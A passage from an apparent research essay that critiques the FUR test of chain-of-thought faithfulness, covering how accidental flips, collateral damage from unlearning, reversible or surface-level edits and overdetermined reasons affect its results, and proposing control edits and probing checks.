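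The 70B result needs the most caution. Mitsuhashi and colleagues reused the learning rates that Tutek and colleagues had chosen for the 8B model, although suitable rates vary widely between models. On ARC-Challenge, the original selection rule gives a rate of 0.000005 for Mistral and 0.0001 for Phi-3, a twentyfold difference. With the reused rates, the 70B model's chains changed about as much as the 8B model's did, with an average ROUGE score of 0.37. But the paper gives no separate efficacy figure for the 70B model, so it is unclear how far the edits suppressed the targeted steps. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer, but an unsuitable learning rate could also produce the small difference they found.

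Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that the models are "less faithful" than the original flip rates imply. I would say instead that FUR's lower bound on the share of faithful chains was too high. That bound drops from 36% to about 14% for the 8B model. The chains that no longer count may still be faithful, but their flips are no longer evidence that they are. There is no such correction for Mistral or Phi-3, because the control study covered only Llama models.

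### More steps, more chances to flip

Because a single flip is enough for FUR's hard score, longer chains have more opportunities to pass by accident. A simple calculation, which does not come from any of these studies, shows the size of the effect. Suppose that each edit has a 2% chance of flipping the answer by accident and that the edits are independent. The chance that at least one of eight edits flips it is

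1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15

About 15% of eight-step chains would count as faithful even if none of their steps mattered. If the accidental rate were 5% per step, which FUR's specificity requirement roughly allows, the figure would be 34%.

Real edits to the same model are not independent, because some questions' answers flip more easily than others. For a given accidental rate per edit, this clustering lowers the share of chains that flip, while counting a flip after any of the five training updates raises that share. For a rough estimate, we can use the average of 7.84 steps per chain that Tutek and colleagues report for ARC-Challenge and the average specificity of 98.3% they report for Llama-3-8B. If an edit changed the answer to its own question as often as it changed unrelated answers, and each step gave one chance to flip, about 13% of chains of that length would flip by accident. If each of the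 five updates were a separate chance, the figure would be 49%. Irrelevant edits to the 8B model actually flipped 22%, so a specificity of 98% is compatible with accidental flips in about a fifth of all chains.

As this reasoning predicts, Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that the flip rate rose with the number of steps for both controls as well as for the real edits, so much of the apparent faithfulness of longer chains comes from the editing. Their controls correct for this fairly well because each chain gets one substitute edit for each real one, which gives both the same number of chances to flip the answer. Comparisons of raw flip rates between models with different chain lengths lack this correction.

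### Stronger edits flip more answers

Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.93 between the efficacy of unlearning a step and the share of chains whose answers flipped. They took this as a sign that the chains were generally faithful.

The correlation comes from their search for a learning rate. Each data point is an average over 30 questions for one combination of model, dataset and learning rate. Raising the learning rate increases efficacy, but it also makes every update larger, and larger updates do more damage. Their results for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA show both changes:

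| Learning rate | Efficacy | Specificity | Chains flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 4.6% | 99.2% | 6.7% |
| 0.000005 | 16.0% | 98.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.00001 (chosen) | 39.4% | 94.8% | 33.3% |
| 0.00003 | 69.5% | 78.9% | 86.7% |
| 0.00005 | 77.0% | 67.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.0001 | 80.6% | 59.5% | 96.7% |

Across these six rows, flips correlate with efficacy at 0.99 and with specificity at −0.95. StrategyQA has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that answered at random would agree with the original about half the time. At the highest learning rate, the edited models agreed with the original on 59.5% of unrelated questions, close to the rate for random answering, and nearly every chain counted as faithful. Efficacy and flips would correlate strongly whether or not the chains were faithful.

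At the lowest learning rates, edits to Llama-3-8B on the sports questions had an average efficacy of only 0.7% but still flipped three chains out of 30. An edit that lowers a sentence's probability by less than 1% hardly removes anything, so the leading answers in those three cases probably had nearly equal probabilities before the edit.

Other rows are more favourable to FUR. For Phi-3 on ARC-Challenge, raising the learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.0001 increased efficacy from 4% to 34% and flips from 7% to 53%, while specificity fell only from 100% to 99.4%. General damage that specificity detects cannot easily explain these increases. Damage limited to the edited question still could, because FUR trains the model on text that begins with that question, whereas specificity measures other questions. Running control edits at each of these learning rates would help to determine whether the answers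 changed because of such damage or because the reason was removed.

### Damage that the usual checks miss

FUR's specificity check can easily miss damage from a single edit. If an edit changed 5% of all answers in a dataset, a random sample of 20 would include no changed answers 36% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of edits reduces this noise, but Tutek and colleagues used the same 20 questions for every edit to a model. Few of those questions are likely to be close to any given target. The average can also hide a minority of destructive edits among many harmless ones. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses the same two checks and also averages specificity over updates, steps and questions.

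The MMLU exam can miss damage from an edit because it covers so many subjects that losing a few facts about metals would barely change the score. It also measures accuracy, so an edit that spoils one right answer and corrects a wrong one leaves the score unchanged.

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) showed how much such averages can miss. They unlearned 50 harmful samples from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, then asked it harmless questions built from keywords in those samples. An AI judge rated each response from 1 to 10. In one test, they combined NPO, the unlearning method FUR uses, with ordinary training on data to be kept. The model's MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 53.5% to 53.6%, but its average rating on the 161 harmless questions fell from 7.3 to 3.7, and the share of responses with the lowest rating rose from zero to 31.7%. With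 gradient ascent and a KL penalty, 75.2% of responses received the lowest rating, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.9 points.

Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for unrelated questions on which the unlearned model failed. For NPO, 82.3% of the questions it found received the lowest rating. The search kept only questions that had produced very poor responses, so this figure is weak evidence of how common the failures are, but it does show that they can occur far from the target. The researchers only partly repaired the damage. When they added the failed questions to the data that unlearning should preserve and started again, new failures appeared elsewhere.

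Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how damage spreads. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) created 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages on ten topics and unlearned each set from a fresh copy of a model. They measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less predictable to the model. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose on average to 5.2 times its original value for the unlearned passages, 3.8 times for other passages on the same topic and 2.4 times for passages on other topics. NPO raised perplexity much less, but the three groups ranked in the same order.

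Perplexity can change without changing any answers, so Su and colleagues also gave the gradient-ascent models multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the unlearned passages, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. The drop on other topics was nearly a third of the intended drop. The damage also varied considerably between sets of passages under identical settings. A learning rate that is safe on average for 30 trial questions may therefore be too high for some of the steps that FUR later unlearns.

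Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured the same decline in more detail. They generated about 353,000 questions on Wikipedia topics at increasing distances from a set of hazardous biology topics, then tested Llama-3-8B models altered with eight unlearning methods, not including NPO. All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the hazardous topics, and accuracy generally recovered with distance. Earlier evaluations of these methods on MMLU had found minimal losses.

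In their results, accuracy fell steadily from one training checkpoint to the next under a method called RMU, while under another called ELM it dropped sharply and then partly recovered. If FUR's edits also cause temporary disruption, counting a flip after any of the five updates will record that disruption as faithful reasoning. A stricter rule would count only answers that are still different after the last update.

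*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, and scored answers by word overlap with the correct ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO produced the most forgetting. It lowered the score for the targeted authors from 49.8 to 27.0, but it also lowered the score for the other authors from 50.2 to 34.4. On Qwen3-8B, a method with a KL penalty produced the most forgetting and again the most collateral damage. A gentler method preserved nearly all other knowledge in the Llama model but removed little of the targeted knowledge.

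These edits were much larger than FUR's, which unlearn one sentence in five updates. The numbers therefore do not apply to FUR, but the pattern of damage probably does. If an edit does most of its accidental harm close to its target, the model's answer to the question used in FUR's next step is among the most likely to be affected.

### Controls that separate removal from damage

A good control edit differs from the real one only in the knowledge it targets. Mitsuhashi and colleagues matched the length of the sentence, its position in the chain and the number of edits. A closer control would also match the sentence's initial probability and how far the edit moved the weights.

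*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026), a study of models that undergo many edits in a row, uses several such controls. One adds random noise to the same layers, scaled to match the overall size of the real edit, to show what a change of that size does when it carries no information. Another runs the real editing procedure but trains each fact towards a different fact's answer. After 100 edits with an aggressive fine-tuning method, this shuffled control produced almost all of one apparent effect (0.45, against 0.49 for the real edits). The researchers therefore classed the effect as a by-product of fine-tuning and removed it from their main results.

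Such controls failed in two cases in the same study. After 1,000 edits, the shuffled facts were so incoherent that they broke the model, which made the comparison meaningless. On a Mistral model, the aggressive method made the weights explode, so noise of matching size broke the model too. Flip rates are worth comparing only if the model still works after both the real and the control edits.

Near-miss questions, which share words or subject matter with the removed fact but don't depend on it, test whether the damage is local. After making a model unlearn "steel is mostly iron", a researcher could ask what copper coins are made of, or whether steel is harder than glass. These answers should stay the same. A second set of questions should depend on the removed fact, such as whether plain steel rusts for the same reason that iron does. If the answers to both sets change, the edit has disturbed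 the whole subject area. If only the dependent answers change, the removal of the fact better explains why the model's original answer changed.

The same idea works for individual words. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether an edit disrupts other contexts that call for the same words as the target. In the magnet example, if the edited model can no longer produce "iron" in a sentence about blood, the edit has removed more than a fact about steel. FUR risks this problem because it trains the model directly against the content words of each step.

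Near-miss questions chosen by topic will not catch all the side effects of an edit. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) points out that edits can also spread between facts that seem unrelated but have similar internal representations, and that tests built around the edited person or object often miss this. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) takes facts that a model already answers correctly and looks for those that an update corrupts, without deciding in advance which are relevant. It would be sensible to combine both approaches, using a small set of near misses for each target and a large fixed set of known facts for every edited copy.

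Repeating the edits with different random seeds would show how stable a flip is. FUR randomly selects the four reasoning steps it tries to preserve, and the irrelevant-step control also selects a sentence at random. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) shows how much results can vary across seeds. In one setting with four seeds, its measure of how far unlearning had shifted a model's internal representations averaged 133, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 206. A flip that occurs under one seed in five is much weaker evidence than one that occurs every time. Repetition would also let researchers estimate an accidental flip rate for each step and judge steps individually, instead of subtracting a dataset average.

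Finally, researchers can vary the strength of the edit and plot a dose-response curve, with collateral damage on the horizontal axis and flips of the target answer on the vertical axis. They can draw one curve for real edits and one for controls. Plotting flips against efficacy alone is not enough, for the reasons above. *Sequential knowledge editing* used a plot of this kind to compare edits with random noise of increasing severity. Its three editing methods had a much larger effect than noise that left the model with similar or worse MMLU accuracy. For FUR, real edits should likewise flip more answers than control edits that do equal damage. If the two curves coincide, the content of the unlearned step made no detectable difference.

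These checks take time but are feasible for small models. A full run for one model and one dataset took Tutek and colleagues nearly 18 hours on average, so five control edits for each step would add about 88 hours. A researcher could then report, for example, that unlearning "steel is mostly iron" flipped the answer in five runs out of five, that irrelevant edits of the same size never flipped it, and that the model could still answer questions about copper and glass.

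## Was the knowledge erased, or can it come back?

Control edits show whether an edit did too much, but an edit can also do too little. After a researcher uses unlearning to remove "steel is mostly iron" from a model, the model may stop writing that sentence while its weights still contain the fact. If its answer then stays the same, the test may have missed a reason that the model used. If the answer flips, the cause may be something other than the loss of the fact.

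FUR checks its edits with efficacy, the relative drop in the probability of the targeted sentence. Efficacy covers a single wording in a single context, so good efficacy does not establish Tutek and colleagues' conclusion that "the information from the target CoT step has been unlearned". In the worked magnet example, an edit with an efficacy of 50% lowered the probability of "iron" after "steel is mostly" from 0.8 to 0.5. No other word could have been more likely, so the edited model would still have completed the sentence correctly.

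In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger propose a much stricter standard. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Suppose that some models trained in a world where the answer is 1948 and others in a world where it is 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, nobody can tell from the resulting weights which world a model came from. Formally,

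I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Researchers have only one world to train in, so they cannot check this condition directly. They use tests that can catch surviving knowledge but cannot prove that none survives.

### Asking for the fact another way

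The weakest check is to ask about the same fact in different words. After editing a model to unlearn "steel is mostly iron", a researcher can ask it which metal is the main ingredient of steel. If the model answers correctly, the edit suppressed one wording of the fact but didn't erase the fact itself. A wrong answer is weaker evidence about erasure, since the edit may only have made the model less likely to produce the word "iron" in any sentence about steel.

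Unlearned models often fail this check. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 unlearning methods on two models and found that they consistently generalised poorly beyond the exact expressions in the training data. Its benchmark also replaces names with aliases, such as "Charles Philip Arthur George" for "Prince Charles". *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that simple rephrasing, or five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. To rise that much, accuracy must have started below 10%, which is worse than guessing on a test with four options, so some of the unlearned models were probably failing to give a usable answer. The same could happen in FUR, where trouble producing a letter could be mistaken for a real change of answer.

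Reversed questions extend the test a little. Once a model has unlearned that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, Wang, Jing and colleagues also ask it who Prince William's father is. For steel, the question might be which common alloy consists mostly of iron. If the original model couldn't answer the reversed question, its failure after the edit is not evidence that the knowledge was erased.

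Multi-step questions require the fact without asking for it. "What is the chemical symbol of the main element in steel?" needs both the composition of steel and the symbol for iron. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built six kinds of indirect question from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books, then put them to three models after unlearning. They score forgetting as

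FQ = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning)

which corrects for questions that were hard to begin with. The table gives their scores, in percent, for NPO, the method FUR uses.

| Kind of question | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.9 | 28.4 | 58.9 |
| Chain of two facts | 60.6 | 25.3 | 65.9 |
| Alias for the subject | 59.9 | 24.1 | 50.0 |
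| General rule applied to a case | 63.0 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Property shared by several subjects | 44.3 | 33.2 | 66.1 |
| Backwards from a false consequence | 26.8 | 51.9 | 41.8 |
| Elimination of alternatives | 31.4 | 4.7 | 15.9 |

On the Llama model, unlearning removed 72% of the accuracy on direct questions but only 27% on backward ones. Results on questions that chain two facts, which earlier benchmarks mostly used, were similar to those on direct questions, so they would not have revealed this gap. Two other methods sometimes made the models better at indirect questions than they were before unlearning.

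The elimination scores may show only that a model can reconstruct a fact, rather than that it still stores the fact. If a question says that the main element in steel is copper, aluminium or iron, and rules out the first two, a model can answer by logic alone. Even when the question doesn't list the alternatives, a model might exclude them using facts that nobody tried to remove. For a faithfulness test, this difference matters less than it might seem, because a reconstructed fact can support the original answer as well as a stored one.

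### Looking inside the model

A fact may remain in a model's activations even when it is absent from the model's answers. Researchers can look for such facts with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's internal state. They can also compare the internal states before and after unlearning. Wang, Jing and colleagues found that unlearned models still carried the target facts in their middle layers while answering. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* measured the similarity of the representations and found them largely intact after a single round of unlearning. It also argues that a small change near the output can severely reduce a model's accuracy while leaving the underlying features in place.

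Deeb and Roger point out that probes read activations and can miss information that is still in the weights. Probes get poor accuracy on models treated with RMU, a method that pushes internal representations of the target material towards a random vector, yet carefully designed prompts can still extract the knowledge. A successful probe is also limited evidence, because it shows that a fact is present but not that the model used it to answer. If a probe finds the composition of steel in layer 12 while the edited model picks the copper coin, the edit may have stopped the fact from influencing the answer, which is close to what a faithfulness test requires.

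### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Relearning tests are stronger because they check whether the information is still in the weights. The simplest version briefly retrains the model on the material it was meant to forget and records how quickly its accuracy recovers. Deeb and Roger object that this has no reliable baseline, because the retraining teaches the facts again and nobody knows how many steps would distinguish a model that still stores them from one that doesn't.

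To test whether unlearning erased the knowledge, a researcher unlearns a large set of independent facts, retrains the model on one part of the set, T, and tests it on the remainder, V. Learning the year of one historical event does not help anyone guess the year of an unrelated one, so if the model had lost the facts in V, retraining on T could not bring them back. But if unlearning had mainly trained the model not to give answers of this kind, retraining on T would reverse that training, and the model would again answer questions about V correctly.

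They tried this with Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. For each dataset, they ran unlearning on facts written as plain text, then retrained the model on 628 of those facts as multiple-choice questions and tested it on another 157. The datasets included years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and hazardous knowledge from the WMDP benchmark. The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method, as long as the facts came from the model's original training and unlearning had done little harm to its other abilities.

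Guessing inflates the 88% recovery rate somewhat. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, the retrained model would score 61.6%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the retrained model would have regained (61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25), or about 81%, of the original's advantage over guessing, which means most of the knowledge was still there.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods left recovery rates below 35%, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. Results on TOFU and other benchmarks built on invented people may therefore not carry over to a model's ordinary explanations, which rely mostly on knowledge from its original training. The birthdays also provided a check on the recovery test. A model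 that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, so T taught it almost nothing about V.

In a harder trial, they taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them using only the second half. The unlearning did not change the layers that had learned the birthdays, so the knowledge must have survived. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35% and returned to 83% after retraining on T. If retraining had not restored accuracy, that would not have proved the knowledge was erased, because an edit could hide each fact in a different place, and retraining on some facts would then not recover the others.

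FUR as it stands cannot use this test, because it removes one sentence at a time and leaves no other unlearned facts (T) to retrain on. A researcher could unlearn the target step together with a few dozen unrelated facts, retrain the model on those facts, and test whether it had also recovered the composition of steel. But this larger edit would differ from the one that flipped the answer and would cause more collateral damage.

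### Which methods resist relearning

Later work has mostly confirmed that unlearning is reversible. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* sorts outcomes by whether retained knowledge also collapses and whether relearning restores what was lost. In one experiment, Yi-6B started with 78.9% accuracy on the material to forget. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty lowered this to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and one pass of retraining restored it to about 77%. That retraining used the forgotten material, so it is open to Deeb and Roger's objection. Retraining on retained or unrelated data also restored performance, but more slowly. Doshi and Stickland had already recovered almost all of a model's earlier performance by training on unrelated data, which is harder to explain as reteaching. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* found that lasting removal without wider damage was very rare, and it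 reports one case that only seemed irreversible.

NPO is not especially robust. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes standard NPO as leaving the model at a sharp minimum of its loss, where small weight changes are enough to reverse the unlearning. Sometimes the lost knowledge returns without any training. When Qian and colleagues rounded the weights of unlearned models to a lower precision, a common way to save memory called quantisation, the NPO models regained 80% to 87% of their lost answers. The usual explanation is that unlearning moves many weights by less than one rounding step, so the edited and original weights round to the same values. Anyone running FUR should therefore test the edited copies at full precision, because rounding could easily erase the five small updates.

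A more detailed explanation of why unlearning reverses comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They took the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the material to forget and sorted the directions in which those activations vary, from the largest variance to the smallest. A few dominant directions, shared by many examples, account for most of the variance. Unlearning mainly shifted the activations along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the shift. Their simplified analysis gives the share of a change that retraining reverses along direction k as

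Rₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If the exponent is −3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change there. A direction with a hundredth of the variance recovers only 3% in the same number of steps.

Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions before computing the loss. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's split, retraining the model on 80% of the facts and testing it on the rest. Each cell gives the accuracy after unlearning and then after retraining.

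| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

MLP Breaking trains the outputs of the MLP layers to point away from their original directions. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant directions from the gradient at each update. Combining both with MCU leaves accuracy close to guessing even after retraining, and MMLU scores fall by at most 1.3 points from 65.1%. Most of the resistance to retraining seems to come from CIR. Without it, adding MCU to MLP Breaking only lowered the retrained accuracy on cybersecurity from 55.8% to 52.0%.

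These methods are worth trying in faithfulness tests because their effects last longer and because they might change fewer unrelated answers. An edit along directions that many examples share can change answers to unrelated questions, which may partly explain why Mitsuhashi and colleagues could flip so many answers by unlearning irrelevant sentences. An edit confined to minor directions might do less of this damage and remove more of the fact. However, the experiments so far unlearned whole collections of facts, and one short sentence may not provide enough data to find the right directions.

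### Edited models that give the new answer but don't choose it

Model editing has a related problem, in that an edited model can give the new answer when asked in the usual way but return to the old one when the format changes. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this *surface compliance* in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They took 1,000 questions to which Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had a stable answer and used three recent editing methods to install a different one. They then asked each edited model to generate an answer freely and, separately, to choose between its original answer and the new one. One version of the choice included an "uncertain" option.

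| Model | Generates the new answer | Chooses the new answer | Chooses it after a passage supporting the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

RLEdit looked nearly as successful as AlphaEdit when the models wrote their own answers, but it raised the rate of choosing the new answer by only 8 points over the unedited model. When an "uncertain" option was available, models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose it far more often than the unedited model did, and chose the new answer less often. AlphaEdit passed the test, but its edited models' scores on general benchmarks fell steadily as the number of edits grew.

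Gu and colleagues interpret the choice as the model's real memory and the generated text as imitation. This is hard to accept in full because even the unedited model chose the new answer a third of the time, although the researchers had selected questions on which its own answer was stable. Generation and choice evidently draw on somewhat different processes even in an ordinary model. A safer conclusion is that two of the three editors changed one process much more than the other.

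The difference in format matters a good deal for FUR, which trains the model on running text but reads its answer as the letter of an option. Its efficacy score also resembles the most lenient of the usual editing metrics, which scores each word with the correct earlier words supplied. RLEdit reached 93.6% under that metric, but 72.5% when the model had to write the answer unaided and 41.9% when it had to choose an option. A high efficacy score in FUR could likewise accompany only a small change in whatever the model uses to pick a letter.

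The same study shows that editing a model repeatedly can make later edits less effective. After a second round of edits installed counterfactual answers, a third round put the first set back. Models edited with AlphaEdit chose that first set 79.4% of the time after the first round, but only 56.8% after the third. FUR avoids this problem by starting every edit from a fresh copy of the original model.

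### Knowledge that survives in written reasoning

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, and unlearning can remove information from the answer but leave it in the trace. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning in such models to include preventing the "indirect" reconstruction of forgotten information through the trace.

In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added written reasoning to the TOFU questions about fictitious authors, trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the result, and then tried to remove parts of what it had learned. They scored forgetting separately for the answers and the reasoning traces, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. When they trained the model to answer "I don't know" and left the reasoning out of the loss, forgetting reached 0.92 in the answers but only 0.08 in the traces. The model still produced the author's details in its reasoning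 but left them out of its answer. Gradient ascent on the traces alone caused more forgetting than gradient ascent on the answers alone, with scores of 0.57 for answers and 0.46 for traces, compared with 0.37 and 0.18. That comparison used the smallest set of facts. With larger sets, training on the traces no longer caused more forgetting in the answers.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, found a similar leak of hazardous knowledge. RMU lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's answer accuracy from 61.8% to 30.7%, close to guessing, but an AI judge still found relevant knowledge in 19.7% of its traces and in 31.2% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. The judge counted any trace that supplied a related fact or correctly ruled out a wrong option, even if the model did not rebuild the full answer. Applying RMU to the traces as well, and adding a term to protect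 general reasoning, cut the leaks to 1.0% and 0% while answer accuracy stayed about the same. Without the protective term, the smaller model's scores on three hard reasoning benchmarks fell to zero. NPO also reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's scores on these benchmarks to zero, so running FUR with larger edits could also damage a model's general reasoning.

Yoon and colleagues found that a model sometimes leaks more when it can't reason in writing. Forgotten answers reappeared when they forced the model to skip its reasoning or replaced the reasoning with a remark that it could answer without much thought. After four passes of training to refuse in both its trace and its answer, the model seemed to have forgotten completely under normal conditions, but it still gave the answers when the trace was empty. The training had apparently taught it to refuse while reasoning but not when answering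 directly. Wang, Fan and colleagues saw no such return with RMU. Answer accuracy stayed near 31% when they inserted an empty trace, though this did not reliably stop their models from reasoning.

FUR has the same mismatch between training and testing, because it unlearns a step in the context of the reasoning chain and then tests the model on a direct answer. If the edit only makes the model less likely to write that step, the model can still use the fact when it answers directly.

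### Which kinds of return affect a direct answer

Later training might bring the knowledge back, but that doesn't affect FUR's result, because FUR records the model's answer straight after the edit. A faithfulness test needs the fact to be out of use only while the model answers the question, whereas a privacy request or a safety measure might need it gone for good. The recovery rate of 88% is therefore less damaging to FUR than it first appears. It shows that edits tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it, which is a problem for FUR only if the model can still use that knowledge when it answers the question.

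Text in the prompt can bring back knowledge that seemed erased. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that unlearning works by drawing the model's focus away from certain key words. Emphasising those words in the prompt, without changing the weights, recovered about twice as much as sampling answers at random from the model's own probabilities. When Qian and colleagues tried both techniques on NPO models, sampling recovered more of the lost answers to direct questions (30% to 49%) than emphasis did (25% to 34%). Both techniques recovered a sizeable part of the knowledge without further changes to the edited model. The magnet question mentions a steel paperclip, and those words may be enough to cue the knowledge even without the chain of thought in the prompt.

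When a model answers directly, it writes no new reasoning that could help it recover the targeted fact. It can do so in the follow-up check, where Tutek and colleagues let the edited models reason again. An edited model might work out what steel is made of from the fact that steel rusts, and choose the paperclip after all. The follow-up left out such recoveries because it covered only cases in which the answer after reasoning had changed too. Counting them would show how often the edited models could still work out the fact with only brief reasoning.

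### When the fact and the flip disagree

If an edit fails to remove the knowledge in a reasoning step, the model may keep its answer even when that answer depends on the step. This is one reason FUR's score is only a lower bound, and the score can be much too low when efficacy is low. In the original study, Phi-3 on StrategyQA had both the lowest average efficacy and the lowest flip rate per chain. Weak edits would produce that pattern whether or not the chains were faithful.

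An edit that suppresses only wording can also flip the model's answer for the wrong reason. The edit may make the unlearned words "steel" and "iron" less likely everywhere, including in the option "a steel paperclip". The model may then choose the copper coin even though its weights still encode what steel is made of. The word-shuffle control estimates how often this happens across a dataset, and asking the model about the fact can reveal it in a single case.

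Such questions should use the same format as the test, which for FUR means lettered options and no written reasoning. For each step, the researcher could write two paraphrases, a reversed question and a multi-step question, then ask each edited copy the ones that the original model answers correctly. This requires no training and takes little compute compared with the edit. It would be best to record probabilities as well as answers, because an edit may weaken a fact enough to change a close decision about the paperclip while the model still answers an easy question about steel correctly. In that case, the weakened fact could have caused the flip even though the model still has it. But if the probability of "iron" on the paraphrased questions has hardly changed, the loss of that fact is a poor explanation for the new answer.

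## What does it show if the answer stays the same?

Suppose a model has unlearned "steel is mostly iron". It can no longer name the main ingredient of steel, and its answers about copper and glass haven't changed, but it still chooses the paperclip. Results like this are common. In ten of the 16 model-dataset pairings that Tutek and colleagues tested, the model kept its answer for most chains, whichever step it unlearned.

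An unchanged answer has four possible explanations. The edit may have left the fact usable, despite the checks. Something else, such as a learned association between magnets and paperclips, may have been enough to produce the answer. Other parts of the network may have compensated for the edit. Or the model's stated reason may have been unfaithful, and the composition of steel never affected the answer.

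Because the first three are hard to exclude, an unchanged answer is weak evidence of unfaithfulness. In an invented example, 50 of 100 chains are faithful, and unlearning flips the answer for 20 of the faithful chains and, through side effects, for 10 of the others. Of the 70 chains that keep their answer, 30 are faithful. An unchanged answer therefore lowers the estimated chance that a chain is faithful only from 50% to 43%, whereas a flip raises it to 67%. An unchanged answer is always weak evidence when the test misses many faithful chains.

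### Two reasons, each of them enough

An outcome is *overdetermined* when it has more than one sufficient cause. In the magnet example, these causes could be the facts about iron and the habit of pairing magnets with paperclips. The table compares a model in which either cause is enough with a model that needs both.

| Facts about iron | Pairing habit | Answer if either is enough | Answer if both are needed |
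|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | paperclip | paperclip |
| removed | present | paperclip | another object |
| present | removed | paperclip | another object |
| removed | removed | another object | another object |

If either of two reasons is enough to produce the model's answer, removing one leaves the answer the same, and only removing both changes it. FUR unlearns one step at a time, so it is poor at detecting reasons that can replace each other. It is good at detecting reasons that the model needs together, because removing any one of them changes the answer.

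An explanation can contain both kinds. "Magnets attract iron" and "steel is mostly iron" work together, since neither is enough to identify the paperclip alone. A third step, saying that copper, glass and rubber are not magnetic, would give the paperclip by elimination, without any facts about steel. Unlearning any one of these steps would leave one of the two arguments intact, so a perfectly faithful chain could fail FUR at every step.

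Unlearning steps jointly would solve this problem, but only for reasons that the chain states, which leaves out the pairing habit.

### What joint edits would cost

A chain of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations. For eight steps, about the average on ARC-Challenge, that means 8 single edits, 28 pairs or 255 combinations. Over 230 questions, the totals are 1,840, 6,440 and 58,650 edited copies. Tutek and colleagues needed an average of nearly 18 hours for a full run on one dataset. If a joint edit takes as long as a single one, all the pairs would take about 62 hours and all the combinations about 563 hours, or more than three weeks.

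A researcher can search with fewer edits. The first edit unlearns the whole chain. If the answer stays the same, the search ends. If it flips, the researcher trains a new copy of the model to unlearn every step but one. If the answer still flips, the researcher leaves that step out of all later edits. Repeating this for each of the eight steps takes nine edits in total and leaves a set in which every step is needed for the flip. This assumes that unlearning more steps never brings the original answer back, which won't always be true, because Tutek and colleagues found steps whose unlearning made the original answer more likely.

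Probabilities can reveal two interchangeable reasons more directly than flips. Let d be the amount of probability that the original answer loses. The interaction between steps A and B is

I(A, B) = d(A and B) − d(A) − d(B)

If unlearning either step alone lowers the probability of "paperclip" by 0.05 and unlearning both lowers it by 0.60, the interaction is 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.50, which suggests that each step makes up for the loss of the other.

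Side effects could produce the same pattern, since a larger edit does more damage. The right comparison is an edit that unlearns step A together with an irrelevant sentence. Trying many combinations also makes an accidental flip more likely. If each edit independently has a 2% chance of causing one, testing the 28 pairs as well as the eight single edits raises the chance of at least one accidental flip from 15% to 52%.

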